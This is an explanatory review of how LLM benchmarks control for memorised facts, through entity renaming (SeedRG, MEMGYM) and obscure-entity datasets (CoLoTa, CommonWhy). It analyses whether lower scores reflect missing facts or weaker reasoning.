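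A language model then proposes a replacement for each entity. The replacement has to be of the same type, such as another composer for a composer, and should be one that models are unlikely to have memorised. SeedRG makes the same replacements in the question, the answer and the documents. In one case the Hurlingham Reggae Band became Mellow Vibes Harmony, and the singer's nationality changed from Italian-Scottish to Galician-Welsh. The model had answered the original question correctly without documents, but it replied that the answer to the new one was unknown.

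Each new question must pass two checks. SeedRG extracts the graphs again and discards the question if they no longer have the same structure as the originals. It then asks a model the question three times without the documents. If any reply contains the correct answer, SeedRG rejects the question and tries other names until one version passes.

As a comparison, Liu and colleagues had a model write questions from scratch, telling it to use different entities and to make the documents necessary for answering. This worked less well, as GPT-5 still answered between 19% and 39% of the questions without the documents. One question was about the nationality of the director of *Pan's Labyrinth*, which models can answer from memory. Another used an invented guitarist for a band called The Echoes, but a band of that name exists and the model had memorised a different guitarist.

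SeedRG did better. The arrows in the table run from the original benchmark to the renamed one, and Claude is Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini is Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Model and dataset | No-context accuracy | Accuracy with correct documents | Answerability accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, HotpotQA | .500 → .014 | .838 → .432 | .338 → .418 |
| GPT-5, WikiHop | .629 → .114 | .829 → .571 | .200 → .457 |
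| GPT-5, QASC | .750 → .140 | .930 → .850 | .180 → .710 |
| Claude, HotpotQA | .459 → .135 | .932 → .730 | .473 → .595 |
| Claude, WikiHop | .386 → .129 | .929 → .786 | .543 → .657 |
| Claude, QASC | .820 → .170 | .990 → .860 | .170 → .690 |
| Gemini, HotpotQA | .311 → .041 | .811 → .514 | .500 → .473 |
| Gemini, WikiHop | .400 → .057 | .814 → .571 | .414 → .514 |
| Gemini, QASC | .770 → .160 | .980 → .920 | .210 → .760 |

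No-context accuracy fell steeply in every row. The samples are small (74 questions from HotpotQA, 70 from WikiHop and 100 from QASC), and GPT-5's score of .014 means it got a single question right. But it had got 37 right before, and chance can't explain a drop that large. Liu and colleagues say in their abstract that accuracy fell by 78% or more, but the drop was smaller in two rows, at about 71% for Claude on HotpotQA and 67% for Claude on WikiHop.

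Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MEMGYM*, had the same problem when building memory tests for AI agents, systems that work through a task in many steps. One test requires an agent to retain facts from academic papers over a series of searches. In an early trial, models that kept no notes still scored .70 to .85 because they already knew the material. The researchers then replaced the methods, people, organisations, numbers and years with fictional ones throughout, which they call fictionalisation. In the next run, models without notes averaged .113, compared with .808 for models that had all the relevant notes.

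Renaming may not account for all of that fall, since Xu and colleagues also fixed the program that checks the questions and the way it retries failures. The score without memory was also not as low in their later set of 1,194 questions. It was .330 on questions with three steps, .290 on those with four and .009 on those with five or six, an average of about .27 when weighted by the number of questions. Xu and colleagues accepted questions with a no-memory score of up to .5, so they tolerated a fair amount of success without memory. They also describe the condition as a check that no single document gives the answer away, so it measures something slightly different from no-context accuracy.

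### What the filter removes

SeedRG's low no-context accuracy is partly due to its filter, which discards any question that a model answers correctly without documents and repeats the process until it finds one the model gets wrong. This would lower the score even without renaming. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model than GPT-5, produced the renamed questions. If it also did the filtering, a near-zero score for GPT-5 was not guaranteed, but the filter could still have lowered that score because models make many of the same guesses. Separating the effects of renaming and filtering would require the no-context accuracy after renaming but before filtering, and the published scores were measured after both steps.

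Models can answer some questions correctly without the source text even when they could not have memorised the facts. Arya (2026), in *RECON*, built a benchmark of 1,604 questions about 24 long case files from criminal, medical and financial investigations. A program invented the facts of every case, and a language model only wrote them up as prose, so no model could have learned them in training. Arya gave the questions to three models without the case files and removed the 190 questions (11.8% of the total) that at least two of the three answered correctly.

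Luck explains only part of this. On a question with six options, three models guessing independently would produce at least two correct answers about 7% of the time:

3 × (1/6)² × (5/6) + (1/6)³ ≈ .074

Only about a quarter of the questions have that format, luck is less likely to help with open-ended answers, and the models could decline to answer. So the wording or the options must have revealed some answers, or general knowledge of how investigations go made them easy to guess. The same applies to the remaining leakage error in SeedRG. The original QASC questions have eight options, so blind guessing would score about .125. GPT-5 scored .140 on the renamed version, which is about the score expected from a model with no relevant knowledge.

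SeedRG's filter is stricter than Arya's, because it rejects a question if even one of three replies is correct. If the questions were yes/no, like those in StrategyQA, the filter would reject between half and seven-eighths of them by luck alone. A model that guesses afresh each time has a 1 − (1/2)³, or 7/8, chance of being right at least once in three tries, and a model that always repeats its first guess will be right half the time.

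Filtering would also skew the remaining questions. Making sensible guesses from everyday knowledge is part of the ability that commonsense questions test. If a filter removes every question where such a guess is correct, the remaining questions will tend to be ones where common sense doesn't help or suggests the wrong answer. This matters less for HotpotQA, which is meant to test the use of documents.

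### Why accuracy fell even with the documents

In the table's third column, accuracy with the correct documents fell in all nine rows, and GPT-5's fell from .838 to .432 on HotpotQA. These drops are harder to reconcile with the claim that SeedRG preserves difficulty. If renaming removed only the models' stored answers, a model that relied on the documents should do about as well as before. Answerability accuracy does not reliably show these drops, because it can rise while *G* falls, as long as *N* falls further.

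Some fall is to be expected, since stored facts probably helped models on the original questions even when they had the documents. A rough calculation gives an idea of how much. Suppose a model keeps every correct answer that it can give unaided and gets a share *r* of the remaining questions right from the documents. Then

*G* = *N* + (1 − *N*)*r*

GPT-5's scores on the original HotpotQA give *r* = .676. If *r* stayed the same after renaming, *G* would be about .68, but it was .432. The loss of stored answers therefore accounts for about 16 points of the 41-point drop and leaves 25 unexplained. The same calculation for HotpotQA leaves about 16 points unexplained for Claude and 22 for Gemini. For GPT-5 on WikiHop, it leaves only 2 points unexplained, and on the renamed QASC, GPT-5 scored 9 points higher than predicted.

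Renaming may have damaged some of the HotpotQA texts. If a program renames a country but not the adjective for its people, or changes a full name but not a later mention of the surname, the documents may no longer lead to the answer. But no model should be able to answer from broken documents, and Claude got 73% of the renamed questions right. Unless many of these were guesses, damage can explain at most about half of GPT-5's failures.

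The rest may come from documents that are intact but harder to use. A model that has partly memorised the original facts can use them to find the relevant part of a passage, but not when the names are new. It may also confuse unfamiliar names more easily. Either would be an effect of unfamiliarity, but neither would mean that the model had answered the original questions from memory.

Liu and colleagues argue that difficulty depends on the structure of the graph. Accuracy dropped when they rewired the relations between the same renamed entities, but stayed about the same when they rewrote the documents and kept the structure intact. This is good evidence that structure affects difficulty, but it doesn't show that two questions with the same structure are equally hard, and the drop on HotpotQA suggests that they aren't.

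They also argue that renaming makes the benchmarks better at telling search methods apart. With GPT-5, the four methods scored between .838 and .865 on the original HotpotQA and between .297 and .473 on the renamed version. On WikiHop, however, renaming narrowed the range of GPT-5's scores from .714–.900 to .457–.557, and the range also narrowed for Claude and Gemini. Removing stored answers can expose differences between search methods, but the renamed questions can also be hard enough to bring the methods' scores closer together.

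## What happens when famous entities are replaced by obscure ones

Most of the evidence so far comes from plain factual questions. To see how obscurity affects commonsense reasoning, Toroghi and colleagues rewrote questions from StrategyQA and claims from CREAK around real entities that few people have written about. The resulting dataset, CoLoTa (short for commonsense reasoning over long-tail entities), has 3,300 items, half questions and half claims, each with a true or false answer. They then compared the same models' performance on the original and rewritten versions.

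CoLoTa follows an earlier dataset, CR-LT-KGQA, which Guo and Toroghi (2024) built from the same two sources. KGQA stands for knowledge graph question answering, the task of answering questions from a database such as Wikidata. Older datasets for this task mostly contained factual questions, and Guo and Toroghi wanted questions that also required common sense. A sample entry in *CR-LT KGQA Dataset Repository* (Guo, Toroghi and Sanner, 2024) explains that nobody could travel from Gujan to Aousserd by car alone, because no roads connect them. *ProgRAG* (2025), a paper on searching knowledge graphs, reports that CR-LT-KGQA has 200 items.

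### How the rewriting worked

Toroghi and colleagues first kept only the items whose named entities have Wikidata entries. Two annotators then independently checked whether Wikidata also held the facts needed for the answer, and the researchers kept an item only if both agreed that it did. They favoured StrategyQA questions with more steps, and CREAK claims with longer explanations that drew on more varied reasoning. The original items they tested are therefore not a random sample of either dataset.

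The replacement for each famous entity is a randomly chosen Wikidata entity with similar properties but far fewer triples. The replacements are therefore less well documented, but not always obscure. One of them is Kim Dae-jung, who was president of South Korea and won the Nobel Peace Prize. He appears in the question "Could Kim Dae-jung form a polo team from his children?", which requires knowing how many children he had and that a polo team has four players. A model's training data may also include text about any of these entities, so even the obscure ones are not necessarily unseen.

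The researchers changed more than the names. They replaced the CREAK claim "All nuns act in holy ways", which they considered vague, with "Léocadie Gascoin considered her job to be holy". A claim about an unnamed civil engineer who designed a bridge became a claim that Władysław Folkierski had probably learned how to design suspension bridges. Another question originally asked whether Tom Cruise could explain mental auditing. The new version asks whether Julia Nickson-Soul is likely to be familiar with it, so it no longer assumes that believers can explain their religion's terms. The researchers also deliberately made some questions harder by adding a step, such as asking about someone in a little-known person's hometown instead of someone in Tokyo.

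Clearer wording should make the new versions easier, while an extra step makes them harder. The original claim about nuns also required no lookup, but its replacement requires knowing that Gascoin was a nun. The difference between a model's two scores therefore doesn't measure the effect of obscurity alone.

The rewritten items require many kinds of everyday knowledge. About a quarter of the questions involve reasoning about time, and 38% of the claims, such as "Martina Di Bari mostly uses her foot when doing her job", involve professions. These percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 200 questions and 150 claims, so they probably describe a sample or an earlier version of the dataset rather than all 3,300 items.

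### From two presidents to two council members

The question about Mitterrand and Obama became whether Liau Hiok-hian and Virginia Raggi could have met while both were council members. The everyday rule is still that their terms must overlap, but the model now needs four dates that appear in far less text than the presidents' dates.

Newspapers wrote a great deal about Raggi as mayor of Rome from 2016 to 2021, but the question depends on her less famous time as a council member. A model that compares the dates of her term as mayor is applying the correct rule but has picked the wrong office.

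Toroghi and colleagues also replaced "did they ever meet" with "could they have met". The change makes no difference to the answer for Mitterrand and Obama. For two people whose terms overlapped, answering the old question would require evidence of an actual meeting, while the dates are enough to answer the new one.

Each item in CoLoTa comes with the identifiers of its entities, the Wikidata triples needed for the answer, the everyday rule, and the reasoning steps in order. Some triples have qualifiers, which add extra details. For example, the triple recording Raggi as mayor of Rome has a qualifier naming the mayor she replaced, Ignazio Marino. Wikidata can also use qualifiers to store the start and end of a term of office.

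Toroghi and colleagues write out all of these parts for another question, "Could someone in Victor Povzner's hometown take a taxi to the Jamjuree Art Gallery?" Their rule is that the gallery must be within a reasonable distance of the hometown and that roads must connect the two. The steps are:

1. Povzner was born in Vaughan, so Vaughan is his hometown.
2. Vaughan is in Canada.
3. The gallery is in Thailand.
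4. Canada is not within a reasonable distance of Thailand, so the answer is no.

The first three steps use facts from Wikidata, and the first also assumes that people's hometowns are where they were born, which is often false. The fourth step applies the rule. In formal terms, the researchers treat each rule as a set of conditions about the entities, some of which can be comparisons of numbers or dates:

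(condition 1 and condition 2 and …) ⇒ the answer is true

Read strictly, this covers only the case where every condition holds. The taxi answer is no because a condition fails, but that answer follows only if the conditions are also necessary. The word "must" in the English version of the rule makes them necessary.

A model could also get the taxi question right without knowing anything about Povzner or the gallery, because most pairs of places are too far apart for a taxi ride. Writing down the facts and steps for each item lets researchers check whether a model's explanation is sound as well as whether its answer is right.

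### The four measures

Accuracy is the share of items for which the model's final answer is correct. If the model declines to answer an item, that item counts as incorrect.

Answer rate is the share of items for which the model answers true or false rather than giving a reply such as "I don't know". Toroghi and colleagues report it because guessing raises accuracy. A model that guesses on the items it can't work out will get about half of them right, and it would get no credit for them if it declined to answer.

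FActScore, which they took from earlier work, is the share of the separate facts in a response that a chosen source supports. Here the source is Wikidata. If a response contains the set of facts *A*, then

FActScore = (number of facts in *A* that Wikidata supports) / (number of facts in *A*)

One of their examples is a response that describes Lee Hyori as a Korean singer who released *It's Hyorish* in 1990. They split this into four facts: she is Korean, she is a singer, she sang *It's Hyorish*, and it came out in 1990. Only the date is wrong, so the score is 3/4.

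A response gets a reasoning score of 1 if every step follows logically from the steps before it and 0 if any step doesn't, and the researchers average the scores over responses. One response that scores 1 includes the inference that Francesco Totti and Ilary Blasi didn't celebrate a silver anniversary because they divorced before their 25th anniversary. A response from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo that scores 0 includes the inference that a biographical film's director is unlikely to fast during Ramadan because the film's subject was an Orthodox Christian.

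The two scores are meant to separate factual errors from errors in reasoning. A model that invents the dates of both council terms but compares them correctly should get a low FActScore and a reasoning score of 1.

### Lower accuracy and steady answer rates

Toroghi and colleagues tested five language models, all from 2024 or earlier, and two methods that combine a language model with a knowledge graph. They used both zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting (no worked examples in the prompt) and few-shot (two worked examples). The table gives the zero-shot results for the language models, with the knowledge-graph methods in the last two rows. Each arrow runs from the result on the original items to the result on the rewritten ones.

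| Model or method | Accuracy, questions | Accuracy, claims | Answer rate, questions | Answer rate, claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | .76 → .52 | .93 → .58 | 1.00 → .88 | .99 → .86 |
| GPT-4o | .83 → .64 | .92 → .72 | 1.00 → .97 | 1.00 → .97 |
| OpenAI o1 | .88 → .67 | .93 → .71 | 1.00 → .97 | .99 → .99 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | .73 → .52 | .92 → .66 | 1.00 → .99 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | .65 → .50 | .84 → .42 | .86 → .70 | .97 → .71 |
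| KGR | .39 → .13 | .80 → .20 | .51 → .17 | .85 → .32 |
| KB-Binder | .11 → .08 | .35 → .14 | .16 → .14 | .44 → .21 |

Every language model was less accurate on the obscure versions, by .15 to .27 on questions and .20 to .42 on claims across both kinds of prompting. The highest scores on these CoLoTa items were o1's few-shot results of .68 on questions and .73 on claims, though worked examples made little difference to its performance.

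Accuracy fell more on claims than on questions partly because it started higher. Most models got over 90% of the original claims right, and Toroghi and colleagues noticed that CREAK's claims needed easier reasoning than StrategyQA's questions. After the rewriting, four of the five models still did better on claims than on questions.

Because a random guess is right about half the time, the raw scores understate the change. Suppose a model answers a share *k* of the items correctly without guessing and guesses at random on the rest. Its accuracy *a* is then *k* + (1 − *k*)/2, so *k* = 2*a* − 1. For o1 with zero-shot prompting, *k* roughly halves, from .76 to .34 on questions and from .86 to .42 on claims. This estimate is crude, because a model's guesses can be right more than half the time, as in the taxi example. Toroghi and colleagues also don't report how a model would score by always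 giving the more common answer.

The stronger models hardly ever declined to answer. On the rewritten claims, o1 answered as often as it did on the originals but was wrong far more often. Toroghi and colleagues conclude that these models guess when they lack the facts, which can lead them to state falsehoods.

Llama 3.3 was more cautious, so its scores also depend on how often it declined to answer. Dividing its overall accuracy by its answer rate gives its accuracy on the items it answered. On questions with zero-shot prompting, this fell only from about .76 to .71, so most of its 15-point drop in overall accuracy came from declining more often. On claims, it fell from about .87 to .59, so Llama also gave many more wrong answers there.

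### Stated facts and reasoning steps

Toroghi and colleagues calculated the other two scores only for GPT-3.5 Turbo and o1, because doing so requires checking every statement and step by hand.

| Model and prompting | FActScore, questions | FActScore, claims | Reasoning score, questions | Reasoning score, claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, zero-shot | .63 → .54 | .76 → .59 | .90 → .89 | .93 → .91 |
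| GPT-3.5 Turbo, few-shot | .64 → .52 | .78 → .58 | .92 → .90 | .93 → .92 |
| OpenAI o1, zero-shot | .95 → .69 | .99 → .63 | 1.00 → .83 | 1.00 → .88 |
| OpenAI o1, few-shot | .98 → .58 | 1.00 → .70 | .95 → .79 | 1.00 → .85 |

Toroghi and colleagues report two differences that don't match the scores printed beside them. For o1's zero-shot results on claims, they give falls of .26 in FActScore and .22 in reasoning score, but the scores imply falls of .36 and .12. Either the differences or the scores contain misprints, so these two results need some caution, but the overall pattern doesn't depend on them.

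FActScore fell in every row, by 26 to 40 points for o1 and by 9 to 20 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Some of this fall may come from the measure. Toroghi and colleagues chose the new entities because Wikidata has few triples about them, so a true statement about one of them is more likely to be missing from Wikidata and be counted as unsupported. Wikidata always contains the facts needed for the answer, but models often mention other facts. Missing triples are unlikely to explain all of o1's fall, especially as GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores fell much less on the same items.

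Toroghi and colleagues also infer from o1's lower FActScore that its correct answers don't always rest on correct facts. This inference is plausible for a model that almost never declines to answer, but the score also covers wrong answers. To test it, they would need to report FActScore for the correct answers alone.

The reasoning scores are more surprising, since GPT-3.5 Turbo's barely changed while o1's fell by 12 to 17 points, ending below those of the much weaker model. The all-or-nothing scoring could contribute to this. If each step has a 95% chance of being valid, a response with three steps passes about 86% of the time and one with six steps about 74%. A model that writes longer explanations for unfamiliar cases would score lower even if it reasoned as well at each step. Toroghi and colleagues don't report how long the responses were.

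They conclude that models can apply common sense well to popular entities but struggle with obscure ones, and they attribute the struggle to both false facts and faulty reasoning. The first claim follows from the accuracy scores, at least for the models they tested. The next section discusses whether obscurity makes models reason worse, which is harder to establish.

### Why access to Wikidata was not enough

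The two knowledge-graph methods, which can look up facts in Wikidata, did far worse on CoLoTa than the language models did on their own, even though Wikidata has the facts for every item. This suggests that missing facts are not the only problem.

KB-Binder uses a language model, prompted with a few examples, to translate each question into a formal query that runs on the knowledge graph. In Toroghi and colleagues' tests, the query often failed to return the necessary information, and KB-Binder gave a "don't know" answer. Its best accuracy was .35, on the original claims.

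The taxi question shows why this approach is unsuitable. Wikidata has no triples for the places a taxi can reach from Vaughan, so a query for them returns nothing. A useful query would look up the countries of the hometown and the gallery, but the question doesn't mention countries. Choosing which facts to look up requires knowing that distance matters for taxi rides. Toroghi and colleagues provide no formal queries for the items in CoLoTa because no single query could answer them.

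KGR instead starts with a language model, which drafts claims. The method corrects these against the knowledge graph, and the model then proposes a final answer. Accuracy was .80 on the original claims but fell to .20 on the rewritten ones, a larger drop than for any language model. The drafting stage may explain this, since a model that has stored little about an entity will produce few useful claims to correct.

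Toroghi and colleagues say that both methods fail to use their language models' common sense. The low answer rates suggest that the methods usually failed before the final inference. KGR answered only 17% of the rewritten questions, and about three-quarters of those answers were correct, the same proportion as on the originals. Its accuracy therefore fell because it answered fewer questions. These results are good evidence that having the facts in a database is not enough if the method can't identify the relevant ones. They are weaker evidence of how well a language model would apply the rule once it had the right facts.

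### Results from newer models

*ARK-V1* (Klein and Ohnemus, 2025) gave newer models a more flexible way to search. The model picks an entity to start from, and a program lists the relations the knowledge graph records for it. The model chooses one relation, reads the matching triples, writes down what they imply, and decides whether to look for more. Its final answer can be true, false or none. For the taxi question, it could begin with Povzner, find his birthplace, and only then choose to check the country.

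They tested this on 200 CoLoTa questions. The table shows results from single runs for five of the eight models.

| Model | Answer rate | Accuracy on answered questions | Accuracy on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | .590 | .822 | .485 |
| Qwen3-30B | .795 | .931 | .740 |
| Qwen3-235B | .715 | .958 | .685 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | .765 | .961 | .735 |
| GPT-5 Mini | .770 | .948 | .730 |

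When the larger models gave an answer, they were right more than nine times out of ten. Their accuracy on all questions was only slightly above the .68 that o1 scored without a knowledge graph, because they left about a quarter of the questions unanswered while o1 answered nearly all of them. If GPT-5 Mini had guessed at random on the questions it left unanswered, its accuracy would have been about .84, which is close to o1's score on the original StrategyQA questions.

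Klein and Ohnemus compare their results with o1's, but they list o1's accuracy as 65% on the questions it answered and 67% on all questions. The first figure can't be lower than the second. Toroghi and colleagues' figures imply about 69% on answered questions, so the newer models are still well ahead on this measure. Part of their lead comes from being able to skip difficult questions. Klein and Ohnemus also didn't run the same models without the knowledge graph, so their results don't show how much of the lead comes from better models and how much from access to facts.

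Some of the remaining errors come from the questions. One asks whether Maria de Ventadorn, who lived in the 12th century, could have spoken to someone 100 miles away. The expected answer is no, because there were no telephones. Two models answered yes because she could have sent a messenger, and another took the question to be about whether people that far away spoke her language. A model may score low on a question like this because it interpreted the question in a reasonable way that the writer didn't have in mind.

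In other cases Wikidata itself misled the models. One question is whether any of Mahmoud Dowlatabadi's works are in the same genre as *The Makioka Sisters*, a novel. The answer is yes because he wrote the novel *Kelidar*, but Wikidata also lists his genre as the short story. GPT-5 Mini and three other models relied only on that triple and answered no.

Klein and Ohnemus also found that models failed to use facts they had already learned. Most models failed when asked whether the city where Francesco Renzi was born has a name that is also given to people, because the relevant part of the graph doesn't include the fact that Florence is a personal name. Any of these models could almost certainly have supplied that fact if asked directly. Giving a model external facts can therefore lower its score if it then relies only on those facts.

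*Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (Moradi Kalarde, Toroghi and colleagues, 2026) trained small open models on one part of CoLoTa and tested them on another. In GRPO training, a model makes several attempts at each question, and the training reinforces those that reach the right answer. The paper's method gives more attempts to questions that are very easy or very hard for the model, so that it sees both successes and failures. Accuracy ranged from 46% to 78%, with the four-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scoring highest.

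That best score is higher than o1's, but o1 had no training on CoLoTa. A model as small as Gemma 3 is unlikely to know more about obscure people than o1. It may instead have learned patterns in the dataset, such as which answer is more likely when the facts are unknown. The scores also match whole numbers out of 170, so the test portion was probably small enough for luck to shift a result by several points.

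All the models in these two studies date from 2025 or earlier, and neither group tested them on the original StrategyQA and CREAK items. Their results therefore can't show whether the gap between famous and obscure entities has narrowed since o1.

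## Whether a lower score shows missing facts or failed reasoning

When a language model does worse on obscure people than on famous ones, it is tempting to conclude that it was never reasoning very well about the famous ones. Written out, the argument goes like this:

1. Replacing a famous entity with an obscure one leaves the required reasoning unchanged.
2. The only difference is how familiar the model is with the entity.
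3. The model's score falls.
4. The original score therefore overstated how well the model reasons.

The third premise is true of every language model that Toroghi and colleagues tested on CoLoTa, but the first two are only roughly true of the dataset. Even if all three were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow, because a model that is unfamiliar with a person usually lacks facts about them, and good reasoning can't supply a missing fact such as a date.

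### How missing facts alone lower a score

Suppose a model answers yes/no questions without being given any text. Let *k* be the share of questions whose facts it knows, *r* its accuracy on those questions, and *g* its accuracy when it guesses. Then

accuracy = *k* × *r* + (1 − *k*) × *g*

Suppose a model is right 95% of the time when it knows the facts and 50% of the time when it guesses. If it knows the facts for 90% of the questions about famous people, it scores 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 50% = 90.5%. If it knows them for only 30% of the questions about obscure people, it scores 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 50% = 63.5%. The score is 27 points lower for obscure people, although the model reasons equally well about both groups. Even the 90.5% slightly understates the model's reasoning, because it includes questions where the model had to guess.

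The same two scores could come from a model that does reason worse about obscure people. If it knew the facts for 90% of the questions in both sets, but *r* fell from .95 to .65, its accuracy would also fall from .905 to .635, so nobody could distinguish the two models by their scores alone.

For OpenAI's o1, the formula with the same *r* and *g* gives a *k* of .84 for CoLoTa's original questions and .38 for the rewritten versions. Missing facts could therefore explain the whole drop in accuracy, but we can't tell from the accuracy scores whether they do.

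A large drop in *k* can come from a smaller drop in the number of facts a model has memorised, because many questions need several facts at once. Suppose a question needs four dates and the model's chances of having memorised each are independent. A model that has memorised 97% of such dates will have all four about 89% of the time, compared with about 30% of the time for a model that has memorised 74%. In practice, a model that has memorised when someone took office has often also memorised when they left, so the drop would be less steep.

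Correct guesses on yes/no questions also make the drop in score smaller. If guesses were almost never right, as with many open-ended questions, the score of the model in the example would fall by 57 points, from .855 to .285, instead of by 27.

The argument's conclusion could still be correct. Even when a model has learned the facts about famous people, some of its correct answers come from loose associations or memorised conclusions. Those shortcuts are mostly unavailable for obscure people, so *r* would fall, and the original score would have overstated the model's reasoning.

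To find out, a tester has to supply the facts, which makes *k* equal to 1 and the score equal to *r*. If a model then does equally well on famous and obscure people, missing facts explain the original gap. If it still does worse on obscure people, something other than missing facts contributes to the gap. CoLoTa includes the Wikidata triples for each item, so a tester could run this check on it. A later section covers experiments of this kind.

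However, supplying only the relevant facts also makes the questions easier by hinting at the reasoning they require. A model given two pairs of dates hardly needs to work out that the question is about overlapping terms. Adding irrelevant facts about the same people would require the model to pick out the relevant ones.

### Whether the rewritten questions need the same reasoning

The first premise fails for the CoLoTa items that Toroghi and colleagues made harder by adding a step, because the extra step can lower both *k* and *r*. They also reworded vague questions, which can raise both. They don't report separate results for the items where they changed only the name.

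Some of the rewritten items require so little common sense that a wrong answer probably means a missing fact. Answering "Is Lowshan located south of Gubadly?" requires knowing where the two places are and comparing their positions. "Would most people in New York be wearing jackets on Rajyavardhan Rathore's birthday?" requires one obscure fact, and a model told that his birthday is in January would have little trouble with the rest.

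Changing only the names can also change the reasoning a question requires. Mitterrand left office 14 years before Obama became president, so a model needs only a rough idea of when each man was in power. If the replacement leaders served a year apart, it would need exact dates.

The second premise has a similar weakness, because one set of questions may be easier to guess. In the example above, increasing the accuracy of guesses from .5 to .7 raises the score on famous people by 2 points, to .925, and the score on obscure people by 14 points, to .775. Part of a gap between two sets of questions can therefore come from how often the obvious guess is right.

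### How much o1's faulty steps count for

The best evidence in CoLoTa that models reason worse about obscure entities is the 12 to 17 point drop in o1's reasoning score. That score does not depend on whether the stated facts are true, so a false date alone should not have lowered it.

But missing facts can also cause bad steps. If GPT-3.5 Turbo had memorised the film director's religion, it could have avoided its bad inference about fasting during Ramadan. If o1's faulty steps are mostly attempts to fill similar gaps, supplying the missing facts would eliminate those steps.

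The faulty steps are also too few to account for most of o1's fall in accuracy. With no worked examples in the prompt, the share of o1's responses that contained a faulty step rose from 0% to 17%. If all of those responses would otherwise have been correct, and half were still correct by luck, the faulty steps account for about 8 or 9 points of the 21-point fall. They could account for up to 17 points if every response containing one was wrong, but that is unlikely with only two possible answers.

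GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy fell steeply while its reasoning score hardly changed, so missing facts are the more likely cause of its lower accuracy. o1's results suggest both missing facts and somewhat worse reasoning, but the extra steps in the rewritten items could have caused part of the decline in reasoning.

### CommonWhy uses the same rules for both groups

Toroghi, Moradi Kalarde and Sanner tried to hold the reasoning constant in CommonWhy, their 2026 dataset of 15,000 "why" questions. They started with everyday rules instead of finished questions.

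The researchers gave GPT-5.1 rules from StrategyQA, CREAK and CoLoTa and asked it to write more. One of the original rules was that people don't need a visa to visit a museum in their own country. From this, GPT-5.1 produced the rule that people don't need a visa to attend an event in a country that grants short-term exemptions to citizens of their country. Two annotators independently reviewed each new rule, and the researchers kept only those that both judged valid.

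The researchers then turned each rule into a question and answer with blanks, such as "Why wouldn't Person A require a visa to attend event B?" They searched Wikidata for real people, events and countries that met the rule's conditions, filled in the blanks, and reworded the results to sound natural. Because the entities came from a database query, a language model could not introduce false facts about them.

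The questions require abductive reasoning, which means working back from an outcome to a plausible cause. In logical form, an acceptable cause must satisfy

(cause and facts about the entities) ⇒ the stated outcome

An outcome can have several acceptable causes, so two annotators examined the Wikidata facts for each question and listed other explanations. The researchers kept those that both annotators had found. For example, they accepted three answers to why An Chang-ok couldn't have voted for Choi Kyu-hah to become president of South Korea: she is not a South Korean citizen; she was born in 2003, after he took office in 1979; and he did not become president through a public election.

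These lists also show why changing a name can change the reasoning. A typical German citizen can visit the UK without a visa because of an exemption, but the politician Katarina Barley is also a UK citizen, which is a second reason she needs no visa.

To compare popular and obscure entities, Toroghi and colleagues divided the questions in half by the number of Wikidata triples about their entities. They drew both halves from the same set of rules. GPT-4o judged a response correct if it was logically equivalent to at least one accepted answer. The table gives the percentage of responses judged correct.

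| Model or method | More popular half | Less popular half | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 68.5 | 67.9 | 0.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.5 | 57.1 | 3.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.2 | 43.8 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.4 | 39.2 | 4.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 41.6 | 40.9 | 0.7 |
| KGR with GPT-5.1 | 62.3 | 56.2 | 6.1 |
| KB-Binder with GPT-5.1 | 20.5 | 18.5 | 2.0 |

The language models' gaps are far smaller than the drops of 15 to 42 points on CoLoTa. With 7,500 questions in each half, chance could easily produce a difference of about 1.5 points. The gaps for o3 and DeepSeek V3.2 are so small that they aren't evidence of an effect, but the gaps for the other three models are probably real.

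KGR, which checks a language model's draft claims against Wikidata, did slightly better than GPT-5.1 alone on the more popular half and slightly worse on the less popular half. Access to Wikidata again did not help with the less popular entities, where a model would seem to need it most.

Toroghi and colleagues also checked the facts in the responses that GPT-4o had judged correct, first against Wikidata and then against Wikipedia. These responses often contained unsupported facts, especially in the less popular half. In CoLoTa they had inferred this from scores that mixed correct and incorrect answers, so CommonWhy provides better evidence. Some of the unsupported facts may still be true, since Wikipedia also has less information about obscure people.

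### Why the gaps are smaller than in CoLoTa

One explanation is that CommonWhy controls the reasoning better. If the extra steps in CoLoTa's questions caused much of its fall in scores, the fall should be smaller when both groups of questions use the same rules. The control is still imperfect, because the two groups can use those rules in different proportions. For example, rules about voting might produce more questions about well-documented politicians, while rules about sport might produce more questions about little-known athletes. The researchers don't report how often each rule occurs in each group.

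The entities in CommonWhy's two halves may also differ less in popularity than those in CoLoTa, which compares people like Obama with people few readers have heard of. CommonWhy splits its questions in the middle, so half of them count as popular however obscure their entities are. Its entities come from Wikidata, where few people are as famous as Obama, and those just above the midpoint are hardly better documented than those just below it. Comparing the top and bottom tenths within each rule would give a stronger contrast and also fix the problem of proportions.

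The question format probably matters too, because a "why" question reveals the outcome, which a yes/no question leaves open. Someone who has never heard of Katarina Barley can tell from the question that she wouldn't need a visa for the UK, and can guess from her name that she is German. A model could also guess that An Chang-ok was too young to vote or was not a citizen. Either guess would match an accepted answer, and the unsupported facts in the correct responses suggest that models sometimes guess like this.

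Missing facts lower a score only slightly when guesses are often accepted. By the formula above, the score gap between two sets of questions equals the difference in *k* multiplied by (*r* − *g*). Suppose a model gives an accepted explanation for 70% of questions when it knows the facts and for 60% when it doesn't. If the share of questions for which it knows the facts were 30 percentage points lower in the less popular half, its score there would be only 3 points lower.

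GPT-4o's mistakes as a judge could shrink the gaps further. If it rejected 10% of good answers and accepted 10% of bad ones, a true gap of 5 points would appear as 4. The researchers don't report how often it agreed with human judges. It may also have rejected valid explanations that only one or neither of the two annotators had thought of. DeepSeek V3.2 scored below the older Llama 3.3 on the more popular half, an odd result that suggests the scores partly reflect how a model words its explanations.

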